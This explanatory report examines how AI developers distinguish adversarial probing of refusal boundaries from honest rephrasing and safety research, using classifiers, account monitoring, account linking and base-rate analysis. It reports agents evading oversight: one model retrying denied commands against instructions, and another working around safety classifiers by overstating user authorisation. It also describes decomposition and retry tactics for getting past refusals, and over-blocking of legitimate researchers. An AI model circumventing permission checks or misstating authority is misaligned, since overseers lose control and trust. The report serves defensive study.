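# Telling adversarial probing of AI refusals apart from honest rephrasing and good-faith safety research

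## Why attackers, honest users and researchers can look the same

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic host large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on their own servers. They train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The refusal boundary is the line between the requests that a model answers and those that it or its filters block. Boundary probing is sending varied requests to learn where that line lies, whatever the purpose. It is adversarial probing when the sender does it to obtain harmful help or to enable someone else to obtain it.

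Developers who search their records for adversarial probing can mistake two other groups for attackers. One group has legitimate questions and rephrases them after a refusal, which is called benign iterative use. The other does good-faith research, which means testing to find and report flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. All three groups send sensitive requests, receive refusals and try variations.

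### How a hosted model handles a request

Developers train a model to decline disallowed requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that get it to give help its safeguards are meant to block. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but that tendency varies with the wording of the request and, to some extent, by chance.

Safety classifiers add a separate check by automatically judging whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained for the purpose matches the response against a list of threats and blocks the response if it ranks as high-risk. A block need not end the conversation. Anthropic's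 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier fires on a biology request to the model Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to a fallback model, Opus 5, which has less biology knowledge.

AI developers also keep records for each account. A classifier flags suspected misuse, but a flag doesn't prove it. Once an account's flags pass a threshold, OpenAI may send the account to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Many people use a model through another company's product, so OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, asks these companies to attach a stable identifier to each end user. Without one, OpenAI cannot easily distinguish one customer's misuse from misuse by the whole business.

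These layers interact, so two people can send the same words on the same day and get different replies. For example, OpenAI switches GPT-6 Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it rates as higher risk. In that setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity help (help that can serve harmless or harmful ends) it would otherwise give. The refusal boundary also changes over time. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

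### What a refusal tells the sender

Someone who sends a request has some expectation of the outcome, and the reply corrects it. Information theory puts a size on the correction. If the sender rates the chance of a refusal at p, the reply carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is one half, and about 0.29 bits when the sender is already 95% sure. Requests deep inside the permitted or the forbidden area therefore teach almost nothing, and borderline requests teach the most. The borderline is also where legitimate questions tend to run into refusals, so an honest user who rewords a blocked question works in the same region that a prober would choose.

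Chance makes each reply less informative than the formula suggests. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) examined two large public collections of chatbot conversations and found near-identical prompts, some exact duplicates, that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Suppose a model refuses a request on the blocked side of the line seven times in ten, and one on the permitted side three times in ten. A sender who starts out undecided can be 70% sure that a request is on the blocked side after one refusal and 93% sure after three in a row, so anyone who wants to locate the line has to repeat requests.

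People who only want an answer also have a reason to repeat a refused prompt, because the next attempt may work. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) traces how people revise story-writing prompts in one of the same collections. On sensitive prompts, 17% of messages after a refusal were resends of the same text, compared with 8% of messages after an answer. For the average user, about 36% of the resends got past the refusal. Both studies cover older models, and the rates may well be lower for current ones.

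How much a sender learns also depends on what the product displays. A sender learns as much from a visible fallback as from a refusal. Even if the answer then arrives, a notice that a request needs extra checks shows that it came near the line. OpenAI went much further with its outside testers, telling them which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. It reports that they could probe likely weak points much more systematically than ordinary access allows. Fuller explanations would also help a puzzled professional, so developers face an awkward choice about how much to tell people they have blocked.

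### Three users and their logs

Suppose three users each send a model six requests. One is an attacker who wants to prepare a poison, one is a hospital toxicologist with a patient to treat, and one is an independent researcher measuring how consistently the model refuses.

| Request | Attacker | Toxicologist | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How a class of poisons acts on the body: answer | How a class of poisons acts on the body: answer | How a class of poisons acts on the body: answer |
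| 2 | Which amounts cause which effects: refusal | Which amounts cause which effects: refusal | Which amounts cause which effects: refusal |
| 3 | Request 2 reworded: refusal | Request 2 reworded: refusal | Request 2 reworded: refusal |
| 4 | Request 2 with a professional reason: partial answer | Request 2 with a professional reason: partial answer | Request 2 with a professional reason: partial answer |
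| 5 | A step in preparing the substance, put as a plain chemistry problem: refusal | How long to observe a patient after exposure: answer | A request of similar risk on computer intrusion: refusal |
| 6 | A smaller piece of the same chemistry problem: answer | A summary of the answers for ward staff: answer | Request 2 again, word for word, in a new conversation: answer |

Nothing in the first four rows distinguishes the attacker, the toxicologist and the researcher. In row 4 of the developer's records, all three give the same professional reason in the same words. The attacker is lying, the toxicologist is telling the truth, and the researcher is testing whether a stated reason changes the reply.

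The last two rows help somewhat in telling the three apart. The toxicologist moves towards patient care, the attacker moves towards production, and the researcher changes the subject. But a forensic chemist might have an honest reason to make the attacker's fifth request, and an attacker can easily add a question about patient care. The researcher's last request could just as easily come from someone testing whether repeated attempts can get past a block.

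Good-faith research can leave an alarming record of hundreds of sensitive requests, systematically reworded. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), for example, compared models' predictions of their own refusals with their actual responses. It used 300 base requests on ten subjects, including weapons, drugs and hacking, at five levels of harm. A third were borderline and a sixth were clearly harmful. Each request also had two paraphrases, making 900 items per model, and the models answered in fresh conversations that did not include the prediction stage.

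The toxicologist's situation also occurs in practice. As of August 2026, Anthropic counted toxicology among the dual-use subjects on which Fable 5 falls back to the weaker model. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a self-described virologist in Taiwan reports refusals on virology questions from a personal account. The virologist says the university has no institutional account it could use to apply for looser safeguards.

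Honest users reword requests partly because the developer tells them to. In a help page issued around the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises people whose permitted request fails to try again with a narrower scope and to leave out unneeded detail. The page also says that if an account has recently sent many requests that look risky to OpenAI's automated systems, this can trigger checks on everything the account sends, and that more such requests can prolong the checks. A toxicologist who follows the advice could therefore make the account look worse by retrying. A later, shorter version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, keeps the advice but no longer describes what triggers the account-wide checks.

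Another reason persistence after a refusal is a poor sign of malice is that retrying and jailbreaking seem to be partly separate habits. Deshmukh and colleagues studied series of related prompts and found that 83% of the first jailbreak prompts opened their series, so those users had a workaround ready before any refusal in it. They were writing fiction, much of it sexual, so the finding is weak evidence about someone pursuing a weapon.

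### Cases that blur the groups

Hobbyists probe a model's limits out of curiosity, often with jailbreaks, but they neither want the harmful answer nor plan to report what they find. Some of their tricks hardly matter. For example, Anthropic says in its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards that it does not intend to prevent tricks that expose the model's standing instructions, which it publishes anyway. Other finds matter a good deal once they are online, because a jailbreak posted for amusement can save an attacker the work of finding it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a technique the top score for discoverability if it is already public.

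Coding agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself, can produce a suspicious record without any human intent behind it. In one OpenAI test, an automatic reviewer denied an agent's command, and the testers watched what the agent did next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial in 7.3% of runs at its highest effort setting, nearly always by retrying much the same command against explicit instructions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did. The denials came from a permission check, so the figures do not measure retries after a safety refusal. Anthropic reports that during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, its model Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A false claim of authority in a log may therefore have come from the software and not from the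 account holder.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns that the company's safeguards may flag legitimate long-running agent tasks, including those with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

Careless researchers are harder to classify. Good faith, as defined above, sets requirements for both purpose and conduct, and company policies and laws add their own conditions. Someone who sincerely wants to expose a weakness meets the requirement for purpose but not the one for conduct if they extract a complete set of dangerous instructions when a fragment would have proved the point, or leave the output on a public website. The developer sees only the extraction, which at that moment looks like a successful attack.

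### What was asked, why, and what an answer could do

Much of the confusion comes from treating what someone asked and why they asked it as the same question. A classifier can judge what someone asked from the text, but not why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. This is an ordinary immunology question, but it could also be part of a plan to alter a virus so that it escapes immunity. Wybitul argues that the conversation cannot show which purpose the user has, because everything in it comes from the user and an attacker can make it up. Evidence about purpose has to come from outside the conversation, such as from a check of identity or professional certificates.

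The harm an answer could do also depends on what else is available to an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would add nothing to an attacker's abilities, even if the request and the motive were identical.

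Harm can also build up across answers that are each innocuous, as in the attacker's last two requests. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse spread over many sessions, argues that developers should separate intent from accumulated capability and track what a user has got the system to produce over time. This avoids guessing at motives, but it helps the toxicologist less, since a year of honest work may yield as much dangerous knowledge as the attacker accumulates. Such a record can show which accounts would be most dangerous if their users meant harm, but not whether those users do.

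### The two costs of error

A developer can miss an attacker, who then gets help towards doing harm, or it can flag, block or ban a legitimate request or account, which is called a false positive. False positives vary widely in severity. The toxicologist may only get an answer from a weaker model, while OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that an entire organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious traffic if it has not given its end users separate identifiers.

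Developers may also count these errors more narrowly than the users affected by them, and any published error rate depends on the definition used. Anthropic describes a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. Toxicology is within the scope of Fable 5's biology classifier, so the system works as designed when it diverts the toxicologist's question. The definition used here is based on whether the request was legitimate, so it counts the same event as a false positive.

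Missing an attacker matters most in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, despite expecting many false positives, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A developer that considers one missed attacker a thousand times worse than one wrongly blocked user will accept up to a thousand wrongful blocks to stop one attack. The blocks also affect relatively few people. Wybitul estimated in 2025 that even a crude rule covering every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries. But those few people can lose help with the core of their work.

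The seriousness of a missed attack also depends on whether it involves one answer or a whole account. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful biology response getting through because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It names persistent probing as the main route to severe harm. On that view, the more serious mistake is leaving a determined attacker's account alone for months.

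The case for allowing requests is stronger for ordinary software work. Anthropic lists debugging, secure coding and installing security fixes as benign uses that its classifiers should allow, since they offer little or no chance of abuse. Wrongly blocking these requests interrupts routine work and can also weaken security, because a defender who cannot get help may leave a flaw unrepaired. The case for blocking grows stronger as the work approaches real intrusion. Developing an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break into a system, is a normal part of authorised security testing, but Anthropic blocks it in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

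## Choosing signals: single requests, conversations, accounts and linked accounts

Developers who search for adversarial probing must decide how much of the record to read. They can judge each request by itself, read whole conversations, follow an account for weeks, or link several accounts that seem to belong to the same people. Each broader option adds evidence about what someone is trying to do, but it also requires keeping more data about everyone, because nobody knows in advance which accounts will matter.

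### Four candidate signs

A user who is probing might keep returning to one harmful goal in different words. They might vary their requests systematically, for example by changing only the stated reason, or send sensitive requests far more often than other users do. They might also drop a topic as soon as the model answers, which suggests that they only wanted to know whether it would answer.

None of these signs is visible in a single request. The attacker, the toxicologist and the researcher in the last section each made six requests, and those requests give a rough idea of how useful each sign is.

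| Sign | Attacker | Toxicologist | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal under changing wording | Yes: the dose question three times, then preparation twice | Yes at first: the dose question three times | Yes: the dose question four times |
| Systematic variation | Partly: new wording, then a reason | Partly: new wording, then a reason | Clearly: new wording, then a reason, then a fresh conversation |
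| Volume | Can be low | Moderate, but steady for years | Often the highest: hundreds of requests in one test |
| Dropping a topic once answered | No: builds on the answers | No: uses the answers for patient care | Yes: changes the subject after a partial answer |

The researcher shows every sign at least as clearly as the attacker does, because the signs mostly measure interest in the refusal boundary. The researcher cares about the boundary for its own sake, while the attacker just wants to get past it. Dropping a topic would fit someone who tests jailbreaks to sell them, but a person preparing a poison goes on to use each answer, as the toxicologist does.

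The main difference in this example is that the attacker's answers combine into a way of making something, while those collected by a researcher who samples ten subjects do not. Whether the requests build toward one result and how many subjects they cover may therefore be better signals than persistence, though these signals would fail for a biosecurity specialist who tests one subject in depth. They also require a person or model to judge the content of many requests together, which is much harder than counting refusals.

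### Why rewording after a refusal is weak evidence

Rewording after a refusal is easy to count, but it does not by itself show that someone is probing, because developers encourage it. As mentioned in the last section, OpenAI tells people doing security work to focus on a defensive outcome and to omit exploit details that the outcome does not require. It gives biologists similar advice about procedural details. A toxicologist who follows these instructions sends a second request that is milder, mentions a protective purpose and leaves out technical detail. An attacker disguising a harmful request might send much the same thing.

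Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* similarly tells people who switch back to Fable 5 after a fallback that editing the previous message before retrying "often helps". It also explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory of past chats. A passage that the user never typed can therefore cause a block, and the user might reword a harmless question several times without finding the cause.

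Studies of real chat logs show that rewording is ordinary behaviour even when nothing has been refused. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled users' feedback on previous answers in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They treated rephrasing as one kind of negative feedback. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained some kind of feedback. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in a larger sample, and users seemed to be reacting mostly to poor answers. A monitor that counts rewording without checking for a refusal would mainly find people who wanted a better answer.

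Checking for a refusal is not simple either. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that 138 of 450 labelled programming conversations from WildChat (30.7%) contained phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to". These were statements about the model's abilities, and they were most common when users wanted something other than text. The models' reasons were not always correct, so some users had good grounds for asking again. The 30.7% figure is much higher than Liu and colleagues' 3%, partly because it counts conversations with at least one such phrase and partly because it covers a different kind of refusal.

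People may also retry because they dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a series of correct answers, made-up answers and refusals. Participants were less satisfied with the refusals than with the made-up answers, even though they recognised that the made-up answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent. The refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety, and the study did not measure retries.

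Retrying can also work, as the resent prompts in the last section showed, partly because replies vary by chance. Kireyev found that nearly all the WildChat conversations in the study used the platform's default randomness setting, so the same prompt could get a different reply the second time.

The strength of a signal depends on how much more often attackers show it than honest users do. If 90% of attackers and 60% of honest users reworded a refused request, rewording would multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Both percentages are invented, and none of these studies followed professionals whom a safeguard had wrongly blocked. But attackers are so rare among users that the ratio would have to be very large for rewording to single them out.

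### One request

For a single request, the developer has the text, the model's answer and the classifiers' scores for both. OpenAI, for example, sorts requests to GPT-5 into levels of risk. Judging requests one at a time works well when someone openly asks for something forbidden, but much less well when the request is one piece of a harmful task, because that piece may be a reasonable question.

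In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) compared how well Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, detects ordinary jailbreaks and harmful questions split into smaller ones. They took biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refused, and others on similar subjects that the models answered, and had a model break both sets into smaller questions. They then tested whether Llama Guard could identify which pieces came from the refused set. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, was 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised the scores to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks.

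If an attacker, a toxicologist and a researcher all send the same dose question word for word, even a perfect classifier could not tell them apart from that text alone.

This level intrudes least on privacy, because the developer has to process the request anyway, and software can score it and then discard it.

### One conversation

A whole conversation shows order and context, such as the toxicologist's turn towards patient care. It also helps a monitor spot a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking steps. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this with artificial transcripts of agents, including 582 that contain such a split task and 583 harmless counterparts. They used one language model as the monitor and let it flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts. It caught 78% of the harmful ones when it saw only the agent's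 latest message, and 96% when it saw the conversation so far.

The same benchmark includes a test directly relevant to boundary probing. It uses copies of 548 harmful conversations, altered so that the agent refuses partway through. In some copies, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so it never does anything wrong. Most of the monitor models still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, apparently because they reacted to how alarming the request sounded and gave the refusal too little weight.

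Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the user got no harmful help. A developer looking for probing might disagree, since a prober's record consists largely of refused requests. But a wrongly refused toxicologist has the same kind of record. If the developer adds such flags to an account's total, users will look more suspicious just because the model refused them by mistake.

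One model wrote all the conversations and simulated all the tools in this benchmark, so the percentages may not carry over to real traffic. Conversation-level monitoring also misses what a user did in earlier conversations. Researchers need fresh conversations so that one test does not affect the next, and ordinary users often open new ones too. The researcher's last request was a word-for-word repeat in a new conversation, so this kind of monitoring would not link it to the earlier requests.

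Checking a whole conversation for probing intrudes only modestly on the user's privacy while the conversation lasts, because the model needs the earlier messages to reply. The intrusion is greater if the developer keeps the transcript afterwards or has a person read it.

### How detection across queries began

Security researchers faced a similar problem with hosted image classifiers. An attacker could send a long series of nearly identical pictures and use the answers to find a slightly altered one that the classifier would mislabel. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting that series with a "stateful" system, meaning one that remembers earlier queries.

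*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how stateful defenses generally work. The defender stores a compact description of each picture and compares every new picture with the stored descriptions. If the similarity passes a threshold, the defender rejects the query or bans the account. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the original detector needed a lot of computation and cleared its memory after each detection, so it caught only a small share of an attack's queries. The newer Blacklight system cut the success rate of some leading attacks to zero.

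Other researchers tried to stop customers from copying a hosted model by collecting its answers. *PRADA* (2018) checked whether the distances between a customer's queries were distributed as they were for normal customers. It examined one customer at a time, so it could miss a copier who used several accounts. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA also barely responded to later copying methods that used ordinary pictures from another dataset.

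Similarity was a strong signal for altered images because ordinary customers had little reason to send hundreds of almost identical pictures. But chatbot users often repeat and reword their requests, so monitors for language models need to assess the purpose of similar requests as well as their similarity.

### One account over weeks

An account's history can show persistence, volume, changes of subject and slow progress towards a goal. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic examined such histories after it enabled Claude to operate a computer in 2024. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and the difference appears only over many requests.

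The system first uses a language model to reduce each interaction to a summary of a few hundred tokens (word fragments). The model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical interactions. Staff review the worrying reports. If a reviewer agrees with a report, they check the interactions it cites and a random sample of the rest. Human raters judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, but the team published no false-positive rate for whole accounts.

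Apart from known red-teamers, who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, the worst behaviour the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam. The most alarming accounts appear to have belonged to these testers, and Anthropic could presumably set them aside because it already knew who they were. It would not have known this about an independent researcher with an ordinary account.

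Brown and colleagues tried a lighter design in their 2025 benchmark. They kept up to 30 of the most harmful-looking prompts from each simulated user's history of 10 to 400, and had a language model judge the user from those. The AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users with the larger of two judging models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model they had trained for the task. False positives increased considerably when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's history.

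A buffer of the worst prompts stores less about each person than a full history does, but it also removes context that might clear them. If a toxicologist had used the system for years, the buffer would keep their questions about doses and discard the ones about treating patients. Summaries of everything would preserve that context, but they would also create a running description of the person's work. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text, which is sensible because a summary of someone's medical or legal questions can reveal as much as the questions themselves.

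AI companies now routinely judge whole accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of all kinds (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). An account can also span several products. OpenAI planned to apply its additional checks on GPT-5.6 across ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex together, so a security engineer's work in Codex could affect their private chats.

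Even a complete account history covers only what happened in that account. One person may have several, and several people may share one.

### Linking accounts: the distillation case

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a detailed public example of linking accounts. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to distill Claude. Anthropic attributed three large distillation campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

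That comes to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer might produce. A typical prompt was no more suspicious. Anthropic's example tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, an instruction that a company selling data analysis might send with every request. The campaigns were detectable because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

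Anthropic then needed evidence that the accounts were linked. In DeepSeek's case, they shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent traffic at coordinated times. Across the three campaigns, Anthropic also compared network addresses and technical details of the requests, and looked for signs of common infrastructure.

Anthropic used evidence from outside the conversations to identify who was responsible. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior employees. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic says it had high confidence in all three attributions.

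The case is persuasive because several independent kinds of evidence agree. But Anthropic does not report how many accounts it linked by mistake, so the case does not show how often such mistakes happen. Resellers make them more likely. One network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so some people behind a linked group may have had nothing to do with copying.

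The method is also better at detecting distillation than at finding a would-be poisoner. Copying a model takes an enormous number of answers, and that volume is evidence in itself, whereas someone who wants one dangerous procedure may need only a few dozen answers.

Honest groups have many of the same links. Hundreds of hospital staff may reach a model through one network address, and a toxicologist's colleagues ask similar questions. A university research group may pay for several accounts with one grant and run its tests from a script on a fixed schedule. Anthropic found the same pattern of shared payment, identical behaviour and coordinated timing, on a larger scale, in DeepSeek's accounts. Such links can show that people are working together, but research groups routinely do so.

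Linking accounts intrudes on privacy more than the other methods do. The developer combines billing records, network addresses and timing with the content of conversations, and it has to examine the connections of many innocent people to find the guilty ones. Anthropic used these details to trace some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The same details could identify an independent evaluator who withheld their name so that the developer would not recognise the tests.

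### Linking requests by their content

A developer can also look for related requests without knowing who sent them. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups conversations by what people use Claude for, with privacy protections. The tool exposed coordinated misuse that was invisible in single conversations, as well as subjects on which the safety classifiers fired too often. The same grouping can help honest users, because a blocked question that turns up in hundreds of unrelated accounts may point to a faulty classifier.

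Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from all accounts. If the request scores high, or its cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

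The team hid split-up hacking tasks among harmless conversations. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the team's new monitor caught 81–87% of the hacking campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with false positives in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Real attackers are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. The next section calculates how that affects the flags.

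The "harmful" tasks in this test were capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which people practise breaking into systems. The team used them as stand-ins for harmful tasks and does not argue that models should refuse them. The results are therefore useful evidence that a monitor can reassemble a task from its pieces, but not that it can distinguish criminals from students.

In the team's own testing, six red-teamers attacked the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. To the team's surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of them across accounts. This was good-faith research, but if the same six people had tested a commercial model without permission, it would have been reasonable for a monitor of this kind to flag them.

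*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer has no usable information about identity. The system first compares the plain meaning of each new request with that of stored requests, and if it finds a near match, it repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses a second text encoder, trained to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together, to search the stored requests for a related piece, and blocks the new request if it finds one. In tests, the system interrupted more than 76% of harmful goals while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

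Inherited decisions stop the system from treating a popular question as a coordinated attack, but they also repeat a mistaken block for anyone who sends nearly the same question, including an honest user who resends it. The low false-positive rate was measured on easy material, because the team excluded from its harmless requests anything that the source datasets or a safety classifier had marked as unsafe. That filter could well have removed a toxicologist's question about doses.

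Storing every request is also a problem. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping user data indefinitely conflicts with privacy principles. They could shrink the store to a quarter of the traffic by merging similar entries, with little loss of accuracy.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses a harder comparison. They collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality that the harmful tasks required. They point out that the groups a developer can see may split one person's requests or combine requests from unrelated people. When honest requests arrive in the same kinds of groups as harmful ones, stronger protection necessarily blocks more honest users. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of the comparable harmless requests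 and 0.5% of unrelated ones. They conclude that a developer needs evidence from elsewhere, such as reliable identity or control over how people use the answers.

### Where the record breaks off

Developers often lack the history that these methods need. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their requests and answers. OpenAI compensates by blocking more single requests on its cybersecurity models. It can still limit a user or an organisation whose suspicious activity passes a threshold. But without stored conversations, it has to rely more on single requests, where the three example users look identical, and a reviewer may have little to check afterwards.

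Shared business accounts have the opposite problem of too much history in one place. The combined traffic of thousands of customers looks like one user with a very wide range of interests.

OpenAI's remedy is a stable identifier for each end user, which companies send in a field called safety_identifier. OpenAI suggests hashing the user's email address or internal user ID, which turns it into a scrambled code. OpenAI can then recognize a returning user without learning who they are.

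The field is recommended but not required. Its value does not carry over between OpenAI's programming interfaces or between sessions, so the business customer has to send the same code for a person every time. Otherwise that person's history is split, and an attacker's progress becomes harder to see. Someone who uses two companies' products will normally have two codes. OpenAI also relies on its business customers to stop a blocked person from opening a new account with them.

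A code that covers too many people causes the opposite problem, because it combines their requests in one record. If a university assigns one code to a whole department, the toxicologist shares a record with a colleague who tests refusals. The record is even broader when a medical software company sends no codes at all, since it then includes users at every hospital that uses the product.

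## Setting a threshold when attackers are rare

Once a developer has decided which requests belong in one record, it must choose how suspicious the record has to look before acting on it. The right threshold depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are doing adversarial probing. When that share is tiny, even a detector that seldom errs will flag many more honest users than attackers.

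### Ten million accounts

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to attackers, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Its detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, so it flags 900 attackers and about 50,000 honest users. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are engaged in adversarial probing, is only about 1.8%. The figures here and in later calculations about this service are invented.

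Many people would guess a much higher figure because they confuse the chance that an attacker is flagged (90%) with the chance that a flagged user is an attacker. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) is the standard account of this mistake in computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

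Axelsson then imagined a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught all 20 could raise a false alarm on no more than 1 record in 100,000. He concluded that false alarms limit how well such a system can work. The same is true of the imaginary service, where catching every attacker would raise precision only to 2.0%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 3.5%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about 1 honest account in 11,000.

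A second look at the flags helps much more. Suppose a review keeps 80% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the detector's. That leaves 720 attackers and about 1,000 honest users flagged, so precision rises to about 42%. However, the service now misses 280 attackers instead of 100.

### Why test results look better

Detectors often look far more precise in tests than they would be in use, because the tests contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) checked eleven evaluations of systems that look for compromised or abnormal agents. In the test sets that also included normal behaviour, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. The researchers then calculated that one of their own detectors, with a respectable AUC of 0.88, would raise about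 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, tested a scoring formula on 588 artificial attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. The formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations, for a precision of 81.5%, which Corll considers good enough for production use. If only one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.75%. The 10% false-positive limit that Pramod and colleagues set is fine for comparing monitors, but with attacks that rare, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

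The base rate also depends on whether one counts queries or accounts. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by models, assumes that 8% of user queries are malicious when it calculates precision. At that rate, the imaginary service's detector would have a precision of 94%. But 8% is a poor estimate of the share of accounts that probe adversarially, because a few accounts could send most of the malicious queries, and many of those queries may have nothing to do with probing.

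### Who is left after the review

The calculation so far treats all honest users alike. Now suppose that 5,000 of them are researchers and security workers, that the detector flags 60% of this group, and that half of those flags remain after the review.

| Group | Accounts | Flagged | Still flagged after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 900 | 720 |
| Researchers and security workers | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
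| Everyone else | 9,994,000 | 49,970 | 999 |

Precision after the review falls from 42% to about 22% because the detector and the review now tend to make the same mistakes. Work that triggers the detector also looks bad to a reviewer. The share of false flags that fall on people doing protective work rises from about 6% before the review to 60% after it, because the review clears the easy cases and leaves the hard ones.

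An overall error rate would hide this. The service could truthfully report that only 1 in 4,000 honest users is still under suspicion after review, even though 3 in 10 researchers and security workers are.

Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect. Their detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless ones that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. When OpenAI introduced stricter cybersecurity monitoring, it warned that developers and security professionals might be affected while it calibrated its classifiers.

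### How flags accumulate

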